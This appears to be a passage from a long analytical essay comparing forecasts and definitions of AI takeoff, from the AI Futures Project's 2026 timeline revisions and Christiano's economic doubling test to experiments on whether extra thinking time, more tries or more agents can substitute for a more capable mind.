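| 12 February | Progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* | At that pace, the story's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| 2 April | AI was completing long coding tasks sooner than expected | Median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) |
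| 16 August | Two new ways to predict an Automated Coder, and a correction for training time | Slightly earlier dates for an Automated Coder, but a somewhat slower takeoff in the model |
| 10 November | New evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 |

The February figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they did not simply adopt the dates in the table as their forecast. The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also moved the group's median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

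In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to an Automated Coder in May 2028.

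The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now included the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can use better software. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the rise from Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months. Both changes concern work that faster thinking can't shorten, a limit More stressed in 1998.

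The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that by November they all thought one would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They inferred from it that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

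That evidence contradicted the assumption that had made the December 2025 dates so late. When the group kept only the full model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one of which gave mid-2028. The model needed so much correction within three months that it is a poor guide to exact dates, but nearly all the methods put the milestone less than two years away.

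The headline forecasts in November stop at TED-AI, which may be no better than the best human experts in any field. The evidence behind them also concerns how soon AI will automate AI research, so it is less useful for estimating how long AI would then take to become much better than people.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the early criticism concerned the assumption that research would speed up so much. One objection was that, by Amdahl's law, the tasks AI can't speed up would keep the multiplier low. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can also change how much of each task the research needs. If an AI chose experiments so well that each was worth several ordinary ones, progress would more than double even if running experiments originally took half of researchers' time and got no faster. This reply is sound for an AI that thinks better, but one that only thinks faster doesn't necessarily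 choose better experiments. For example, they estimated that the superhuman coder would make coding 100 times faster but research only five times faster.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, objected more broadly that research depends so heavily on computing power and data that a software-driven explosion would probably give less than a tenfold gain in efficiency before stalling. They also thought that automating AI research would take such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered the first point with a higher estimate of the returns to research. They answered the second by saying that companies had strong reasons to automate their own research early and plenty of data for doing so. Coding was among the first kinds of work that AI took over, which supports their second answer.

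The amount of guesswork is harder to defend. Within five weeks of the superhuman coder forecast's publication, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback. *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records that this noticeably lengthened his timelines. He also added an analysis of how much the results depended on assuming that progress would get faster and faster. In December 2025 the takeoff forecast gained a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The forecast describes this as unfortunate but necessary, since there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it means the exact multipliers deserve little weight.

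The criticism most relevant to the old stages came after the November revision. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) objected to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more advance in AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect this step to take longer think other things will delay it, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's report concerned only AI research, so Tadepalli argued that it gives those people no reason to change their minds.

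In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained the group's view by saying that they expected many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher to transfer to other fields. They guessed that the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field would be only about half as large as the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. In the December 2025 model, the translation from research ability to general ability is also described as very rough. Tadepalli therefore identifies a real gap in the forecast. If an AI has to watch patients for three years to learn how a treatment works, no research multiplier will shorten that time.

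Tom Davidson, who has built several takeoff models, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the evidence strongly favoured an earlier date for automating AI research but only moderately favoured an intelligence explosion afterwards. He still thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow later progress. A forecaster can therefore accept the November date for the superhuman AI researcher and still expect that system to remain the best AI for years.

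Tadepalli summarized the TED-AI forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. By the group's own definitions, TED-AI comes before superintelligence, since it only has to equal the best experts. Bostrom's changing definitions caused the same problem. Someone who reads "35–65%" as the chance of AI far above every human by the end of 2027 will overstate what Lifland and his colleagues predicted.

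### One continuum from AGI to Universal AI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, places three kinds of AI on a single continuum but gives no dates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. In virtually every field, artificial general superintelligence outperforms well-organised groups of thousands of human experts working together for a long time. Universal AI is the theoretical upper limit, which no real machine can reach.

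The scale takes its inspiration from a measure of intelligence proposed by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the paper's authors. They defined an agent's intelligence as its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for 1/1,024 as much. Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter had earlier described such an agent, called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and plans for the best expected result. No computer can calculate its choices exactly, but real systems can approximate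 them.

The formula does not include how long an agent thinks before each move. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain but made the same choices would get the same score. If the upload used its extra time to think longer before each move and chose better, its score would rise. The measure therefore captures Vinge's weak superhumanity only where speed leads to better decisions.

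The informal definition of superintelligence is different, because many AIs working together can meet it. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger versions of current systems, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and large groups of cooperating agents. They suggest that the fourth could work even if no single AI became much more intelligent. Millions of AGIs, each only about as able as an ordinary person, could outperform an organisation of thousands of experts if they cooperated well enough. Such a group would be superintelligent by this definition but far below Vinge's strong superhumanity.

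Genewein and colleagues also describe an obstacle that could keep AI at that stage. Current systems learn from words and symbols that people have already chosen, and may be unable to invent entirely new basic concepts. For example, an AI trained only on the physics known before Newton might struggle to arrive at general relativity without doing its own experiments. Thinking faster wouldn't help much if it never formed the necessary concept. They think AI that learns by acting in the physical world, or in detailed simulations, might overcome this limit. They leave open how much the various obstacles will slow progress, and suggest that AGI may lead to a series of large changes instead of a single abrupt one.

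### Which stages are weak and which are strong

None of these stages matches Vinge's pair exactly. The nearest equivalents are:

| Stage | Nearest older term | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's automated researchers | Weak | They also share what they learn, so each may have better judgement than any person |
| Aschenbrenner's superintelligence | Strong | He compares people to schoolchildren, who have the same kind of mind as adults |
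| Superhuman coder (2025) | Weak, in coding only | It may be below human level at other work |
| Automated Coder | Human-level or weak, in coding only | It could replace people through speed, low cost or better code |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Weak, in AI research only | It may lack expert ability in other fields |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Between weak and strong, in AI research only | It thinks better than any living researcher, but perhaps not better than any possible human |
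| TED-AI | Human-level or weak, in nearly all fields | It has to equal the best experts, whom no single person matches in every field |
| Artificial superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Strong | Its lead is a multiple of the differences between professionals |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Either | A large enough group of human-level AIs would qualify |
| Universal AI | Beyond strong | It is a mathematical limit that nobody can build |

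The superintelligent AI researcher is the hardest to classify as weakly or strongly superhuman. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested that a thousand or a million Earths would probably produce someone with about ten times the research taste of anyone alive, and that this person corresponds loosely to their superintelligent researcher. Such a person would still have a human brain. By Stross's 1998 definition, the AI is more than weakly superhuman, because it would beat the best living researcher even with the same information and subjective time, but the gap between it and people is far smaller than the gap between people and dogs.

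Kokotajlo and Lifland do expect AI to go that far eventually. They wrote that former world champion Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still never play as well as the best programs, which is Vinge's dog example with a human in the dog's place. They also expected AI to make discoveries that people could never make, for which the progress multiplier would in effect be infinite. But none of their four milestones marks where this begins. An AI could reach that point in one field while still at the superhuman AI researcher stage, as chess programs did long before AI could do research. In most fields, it might not get there until well after it met their definition of superintelligence.

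## Forecasts that measure takeoff without the stages

Lifland and colleagues were still forecasting named milestones in November 2026, but many other forecasters have stopped dividing the range above human level into stages. They instead measure takeoff by indicators such as economic growth or the share of human work that AI can do.

One reason is that the old terms were hard to apply. AI Impacts observed that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Another reason is that the question changed. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one disagreed mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. Christiano thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. He took his opponents to expect a world much like that of 2018, except that one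 project was about to gain a decisive lead. Stages that begin at human level can't describe this disagreement, because it is about the years before AI reaches that level.

### An economy that doubles

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even in this "slow" takeoff, output would grow by about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, about four times as fast as in the 15-year doubling that Hanson described.

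Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as large an effect, so the worse version should affect the economy first. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He thought the best counterargument was that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees despite being close relatives. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers would make every early AI as useful as they could.

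*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show what the test requires. If AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. In one case AI output starts at 1.4 and triples every year. In the other it starts at 0.0014 and grows tenfold every year. World output is then:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
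|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples | 101 | 107 | 119 | 147 | 226 | 456 |
| AI output grows tenfold | 100 | 103 | 106 | 111 | 127 | 256 |

In both cases the first one-year doubling begins at about year 4. If AI output triples each year, world output more than doubles in the four years before that, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, world output rises by only about a quarter over the same period, so the takeoff is fast. With these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast is AI growth of a little over threefold a year.

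Even in the slow case, AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. This path fails the companion test. The first two-year doubling of world output begins soon after year 2, and if the same trends held earlier, output grew by less than half in the eight years before that, rather than doubling. Christiano expected takeoff to pass both tests, so this path is faster than the one he had in mind.

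The doubling test is easier to apply than the old stages because statisticians already measure output and nobody has to decide when AI reached human level. But output doesn't measure how good any mind is. Hanson's manufactured workers could double the economy every month or so even if none of them thought better than a person. That would be a very fast takeoff by Christiano's test, and all of it could happen within the weakly superhuman stage.

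Output may also respond too late. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could bring about a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, well before growth speeds up. Output can also barely reflect a large improvement in AI. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the rest alone. A basket of goods that used to cost 100 now costs 55, so the same money buys 82% more. If that half instead becomes ten thousand times cheaper, a further thousandfold drop, the basket costs just over 50 and the same money buys about 100% more than it did originally.

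The definition of "fast takeoff" can change a forecast even when the forecaster's expectations stay the same. Kokotajlo once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the doubling test.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated what AI can do from its effects on the economy and concentrated on its capabilities. He defined takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could automate all of them as well as a human professional. Businesses need not have adopted the AI, and many systems together can meet the standard.

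The model rests on "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute means an AI that can do more tasks. The length of takeoff is then roughly a division:

takeoff time = gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

The gap and the growth rate are both multiples, so the calculation uses their logarithms, or powers of ten.

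| Case | Gap | Growth per year | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 0.5 years |
| Median | About 3,000 times | About 20 times | 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | About 3 times | 16 years |

Davidson had little evidence for estimating the gap. Differences in intelligence between people suggest a small gap, because their brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests a larger gap, because it took about a hundredfold increase in compute and brought AI nowhere near full automation.

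The growth rate rises during takeoff because investors spend more and because AI does more of the research. To allow for bottlenecks, Davidson used a standard formula from economics. A simplified version with equal weights is:

research output = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here L is the work AI can do, K is everything else the research needs, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Both K and L start at 1. Setting ρ to −1 gives Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can be sped up, so unlimited AI labour at most doubles output. Davidson chose −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. A hundredfold increase in L then raises output 3.3 times, and no increase in L can raise it more than fourfold. If ρ is close to zero, the same hundredfold increase raises output about tenfold. Much of the disagreement between More and Vinge about slow experiments is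 about the value of ρ.

Davidson's best guess was that the next step, from full automation to AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take one to twelve months. He estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI software took about 40,000 researcher-years at the time of his report, and assumed it would take 100 times that, or 4 million, by the time AI could do everything. A tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks if they lost no time to coordination, but Davidson estimated that the first doubling would take about a month.

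Bostrom measured takeoff from human level upwards, whereas Davidson's three years end at roughly human level. Only Davidson's further year or less covers the range that Vinge's two terms describe, so the three years do not belong in a comparison of takeoff forecasts.

This measure adds up tasks one by one, so it does not need a single moment at which AI becomes human-level. In principle people can watch the percentage rise, but a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum had to ask, in *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has...*, whether anyone had estimated where AI then stood. Without an agreed count, AI could pass the 20% mark without forecasters noticing, and the mark is arbitrary. The measure also stops at 100%, so an AI that does every task as well as a professional gets the same score as one that does every task far better.

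In the model's main scenario, investors recognize AI's potential in about 2034 and full automation arrives in about 2043. The actual investment boom came roughly a decade earlier than in that scenario. Davidson has since turned to studying how quickly software alone would improve once AI does the research.

### How long a human would need

Another way to avoid using a single human level is to compare AI with people working under a time limit. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task.

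| Time for the experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, making a new scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

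Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, ended his time scale at one year because people can usually split longer projects into parts that don't require anyone to understand the whole. He added a second number for performance above human level, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually used "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working for a year.

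On this scale, a system can be at human level on long tasks and far above it on short ones. Ngo expected that the first AI to match experts given 100 hours would be much better than any human at one-hour tasks. People don't need to agree on which tasks define human level, because the scale rates a system separately for each length of task.

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He guessed in the comments that this time, t, would grow tenfold every year and a half, though he said he could easily be persuaded to halve or double that period. At that rate t would be about four minutes in late 2026 and reach a year in about 2034. Kokotajlo replied that growth would speed up, partly because AI that could handle tasks of about half an hour would already be automating much of AI research. AI was handling software tasks much longer than four minutes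 by late 2026, which supports Kokotajlo, but Ngo's scale requires success at most cognitive tasks, not just those in software.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. One commenter compared summarising a 10,000-page book with working out the principles of a new kind of laser sensor, each of which takes a person about a month. The commenter expected the summary to be much easier for AI, because designing the sensor means developing concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. Another commenter objected that some tasks take people longer than a year, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch. That commenter thought an AI that could do every existing job but could not learn new ones would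 still fall short of people.

The scale also ignores how fast the AI works, because Ngo limits the humans' time but not the AI's. A strongly superhuman mind is easier to describe than a weakly superhuman one, because it outperforms the humans at every value of t and n. However, no experiment could verify that. Even a one-year test would take a year of work from each of a large number of experts, and a test against eight billion people is impossible.

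### Performance crossed with breadth

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's scale, which compares AI with a percentile of the people who have a given skill. The scale has five levels of performance and two of breadth. A "narrow" system does one task or a limited set of them, while a "general" one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

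| Grade | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
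| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

The examples reflect the state of AI in September 2023. A revision two years later kept them but renamed the fourth grade, which had been "Virtuoso".

A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues did not fix how many tasks "most" means, but they thought it would be a very high percentage and probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left building a benchmark to others.

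Every system that outperforms the best human gets the fifth grade, because the grades are based on percentiles, which can't go above 100. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion therefore gets the same grade as one that no human will ever beat again. Morris and colleagues expected a superintelligence to have some abilities that people lack altogether, perhaps including communication with animals. That is close to Vinge's idea of a mind that is better in kind, but a system with such abilities would get the same grade as one that only does human tasks slightly better than anyone alive.

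The scale's undivided top grade matters when people use the scale to define other terms. *From AGI to ASI* takes its definition of AGI from the scale's "Competent AGI" grade, but requires a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of experts. A system could therefore reach the top grade, which Morris and colleagues also call artificial superintelligence, and still fall far short of superintelligence as *From AGI to ASI* defines it.

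Most criticism has concerned the other axis, generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that real systems are not simply narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues drop the single grade. They propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms on each.

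The comparison group also differs. Morris and colleagues compared AI with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The 99th percentile is therefore a lower bar in a field such as mathematics, where few people in the sample will have much training, but very few people would reach it in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system that reached it in all ten would still need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The sample's best score would be a stronger test, but its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

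Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. This restores part of Vinge's distinction, since a weakly superhuman system could be recognized by its ordinary profile and very fast responses. A strongly superhuman mind would be much harder to recognize, because each faculty's score still stops at 100%.

### Months from "weakly general" AI

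On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be...* how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow. A system counts as weak AGI if it passes a short list of tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The term resembles the older "weakly superhuman" stage, but "weak" here doesn't refer to speed, and the AI need not be superhuman at anything.

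The four tests are a fairly easy version of the Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT university entrance exam, and a classic Atari video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had passed all but the game. But Mollick credited a different model with each success, and Metaculus requires one system to pass all four. The start of the forecast period may therefore depend on when a general-purpose system can play the Atari game well.

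The end point is much more demanding. A superintelligent AI must do anything that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or be able to learn or invent a way to do it within a week. The tasks include professional football and brain surgery, though the AI may build other machines to do them. The standard is extremely broad but not especially high, since the AI only has to equal the best human in each field.

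The median forecast has fallen steadily:

| Date | Median time from weakly general to superintelligent AI | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 283 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | 332 |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 months | 357 |

The middle half of the latest forecast runs from 8.45 to 117 months. In November 2024, forecasters on casens's question gave about a 2% chance to a gap of less than a day and about 11% to one of more than 50 years. Much of the expected delay may come from robotics. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 22.4 months for a superintelligent "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions), ten months less than for a superintelligence that must also master physical work. The two questions had different forecasters, so the comparison is rough.

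Written criteria let forecasters score their predictions, which nobody could do with Vinge's terms. But the 28 months mainly cover progress through the human range, from a system that passes four easy tests to one that equals every champion. We can infer very little from them about how long AI would take to get far beyond the champions.

The separate medians also fit together badly. In mid-2026, Metaculus's median date for the first weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding the 28 months forecast between that and superintelligence gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general AI", November 2030. Medians don't add up exactly, and the questions drew different numbers of forecasters, but general AI is the less demanding milestone and should not arrive after an AI that equals the best human at everything.

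The forecasts for economic growth are even further from the forecasts for ability. The median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.41% a year, from only 35 forecasters. At that rate, the economy would take almost ten years to double, too slow to pass even the first half of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet by the other medians, superintelligence would have existed for more than two years at that five-year mark.

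## How far speed and numbers can replace a better mind

Vinge assumed in his dog example that extra time cannot make up for a lesser mind, while Bostrom thought that in principle it could. Experiments could partly answer how much time it would take.

No researcher has designed an experiment to test Vinge's distinction. The closest evidence comes mostly from games and language-model tests in which one side has more time, players or tries and the other has more skill. These show how far extra thinking can make up for less skill, but they cover narrow tasks, and the differences in skill are far smaller than the one between a dog and a person.

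### Many players against one

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

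Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the game as evidence of how much combining minds improves performance. He estimated that the people voting on a typical move had about 10<sup>18</sup> synapses (connections between brain cells) among them, while Kasparov had about 10<sup>14</sup>. The team of thousands played far better than its best individual members, but still lost to Kasparov.

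Like Solomonoff, he attributed much of this to people being able to share their thinking only by talking. A strong player on the team could not transfer chess skill directly to the others the way an AI could to its copies.

Yudkowsky later added a footnote that weakens the evidence. Kasparov was reading the World Team's forums during the game, so he could follow their thinking without revealing his own. Yudkowsky also conceded that many voters were too weak to add much to the analysis, so we can't infer how 5,000 players nearly as good as Kasparov would have done. Kasparov also had months to think, so the game tests the effect of numbers but not of speed.

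Yudkowsky thought speed was worth more than numbers. He judged that an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do, perhaps because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Computers are very good at long chains of steps. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks, while a 2013 processor could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> operations one after another in a day. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage because a single operation does far less than a remark.

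### Thinking longer against training longer

Board-game programs allow a more exact comparison, because their designers can vary skill and thinking time separately. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero algorithm. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. More training produces a better network, while a larger search gives the same network more thinking time.

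On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search. At that rate, a network would need about 225 times as much search to match one trained with a hundred times the computing power.

The same figures give a price in rating points. In Jones's experiments, a tenfold increase in training was worth about 500 points, so a fifteenfold increase in search was worth about the same, or 128 points for each doubling. A player 800 points behind an opponent would win only about one game in a hundred. The amount of extra thinking it takes to close that gap depends heavily on what each doubling is worth:

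| Points gained per doubling of thinking time | Doublings needed to gain 800 points | Thinking time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (illustration) | 16 | 65,536 times as much |
| 100 (illustration) | 8 | 256 times as much |
| 128 (from Jones's Hex results) | 6.25 | About 76 times as much |

If each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points, a player who used to spend three minutes on a move would need about 136 days per move to match the opponent. Bostrom's upload, which runs a thousand times faster than a brain, would gain about 500 points and remain well behind. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the captors, would gain almost 1,000 points and overtake the opponent.

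These figures assume that every doubling adds the same number of points. If the first instead adds 50 points and each later one adds 5% less than the one before, closing the gap takes more than 31 doublings, or nearly three billion times the thinking time. If each adds 10% less than the one before, the total never passes 500 points, so no amount of thinking time can close the gap.

Jones found that each network's playing strength rose with the size of the search and then levelled off, though the largest search tested was only 512 times the smallest. An exhaustive search would eventually play perfectly with any network, as Bostrom's argument implies. But the board's 81 cells allow up to 3<sup>81</sup> positions, or about 4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so such a search would take far too long to be practical.

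One of Jones's results favours the view that better and faster minds differ only in degree. A program with twice the computing power of its opponent won about two-thirds of their games of Hex. The odds are the same in a simpler contest, in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many wins two-thirds of the time without being any better at drawing. Jones suggested that skill at Hex might likewise depend on how many strategies a player has to choose from, though the match could be a coincidence. Playing strength also rose smoothly with training, without the jumps that might have shown that a network had suddenly learned a key idea.

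*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from computing power in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. All these games have fixed rules, and the networks in each comparison share a general design. Vinge's dog and its owner have brains of different designs, so the exchange rate between them could be far worse than fifteen to ten.

### Many tries by one model

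Language models make it possible to test numbers without the problems of a human crowd, because a developer can ask one model the same question thousands of times. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of solving it within a hundred tries, and is almost certain to within a thousand. If it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, a thousand tries give it only a 1% chance. If its chance of success on each try is exactly zero, more tries don't help. Vinge in effect assumed this about dogs and human insight.

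*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far repeated tries can make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to fix real software bugs, and automatic tests checked its work. With one try per bug, it fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 tries per bug, at least one attempt worked for 56%, more than the 43% that the best system of the time, a stronger one, fixed with a single try.

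Each tenfold increase in tries raises the share of faults fixed by about 17 percentage points on average. At that rate, the model would need more than 100,000 tries per fault to fix them all, and the gain would probably shrink because the hardest faults are fixed last.

The large gains also depended on a reliable way to recognise correct answers. On tasks without automatic checks, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer or using another model to choose one. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred tries, even though further tries kept producing correct answers to more of the problems. A fast mind that cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones would have the same problem.

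### Whether training adds abilities or saves tries

By 2025, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, had produced large gains in mathematics and programming. That year researchers began to argue about whether some of the improvement in newer models was only that they needed fewer tries to get a correct answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try or a few at each problem. With many tries, the original "base" models caught up and then solved more. On one set of mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good answers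 more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning, and had made some solutions harder to find.

If they are right, part of what makes a mind look better is that it reaches the same answers in less time. This makes little difference to someone asking a single question, for whom a model that is right 60% of the time is plainly more useful than one that is right 1% of the time. But it matters for takeoff, because a company could then match some improvements in quality just by running an older model more often.

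One reply was that the base models had been lucky. Answers in the AIME, an American school maths competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted a try as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. By that standard, the trained models stayed ahead however many tries each model had.

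Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many tries it was given.

That is the best evidence in the dispute that training can add an ability, but it can't show that the starting model's chance of success was zero. A model that fails a thousand times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The two sides' results are compatible. Brief training on familiar kinds of problem may mostly reduce the number of tries a model needs, while long training on unfamiliar kinds may let it solve problems it wouldn't have solved in any practical number of tries. The models in these experiments were much less capable than those of late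 2026.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Lucky guesses are much less of a worry when the answer is a formal proof, because a computer can check every step. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published such a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* shows that a fluid starting at rest can blow up, although its total energy stays finite, when it is driven by a smooth outside force, which one version of the official problem allows.

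OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found the proof. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and some groups tried to prove that blow-up never happens. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups. In the New York Times article *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, a researcher at the company compared the staff to a bumblebee carrying pollen.

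The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many agents from other problems partway through.

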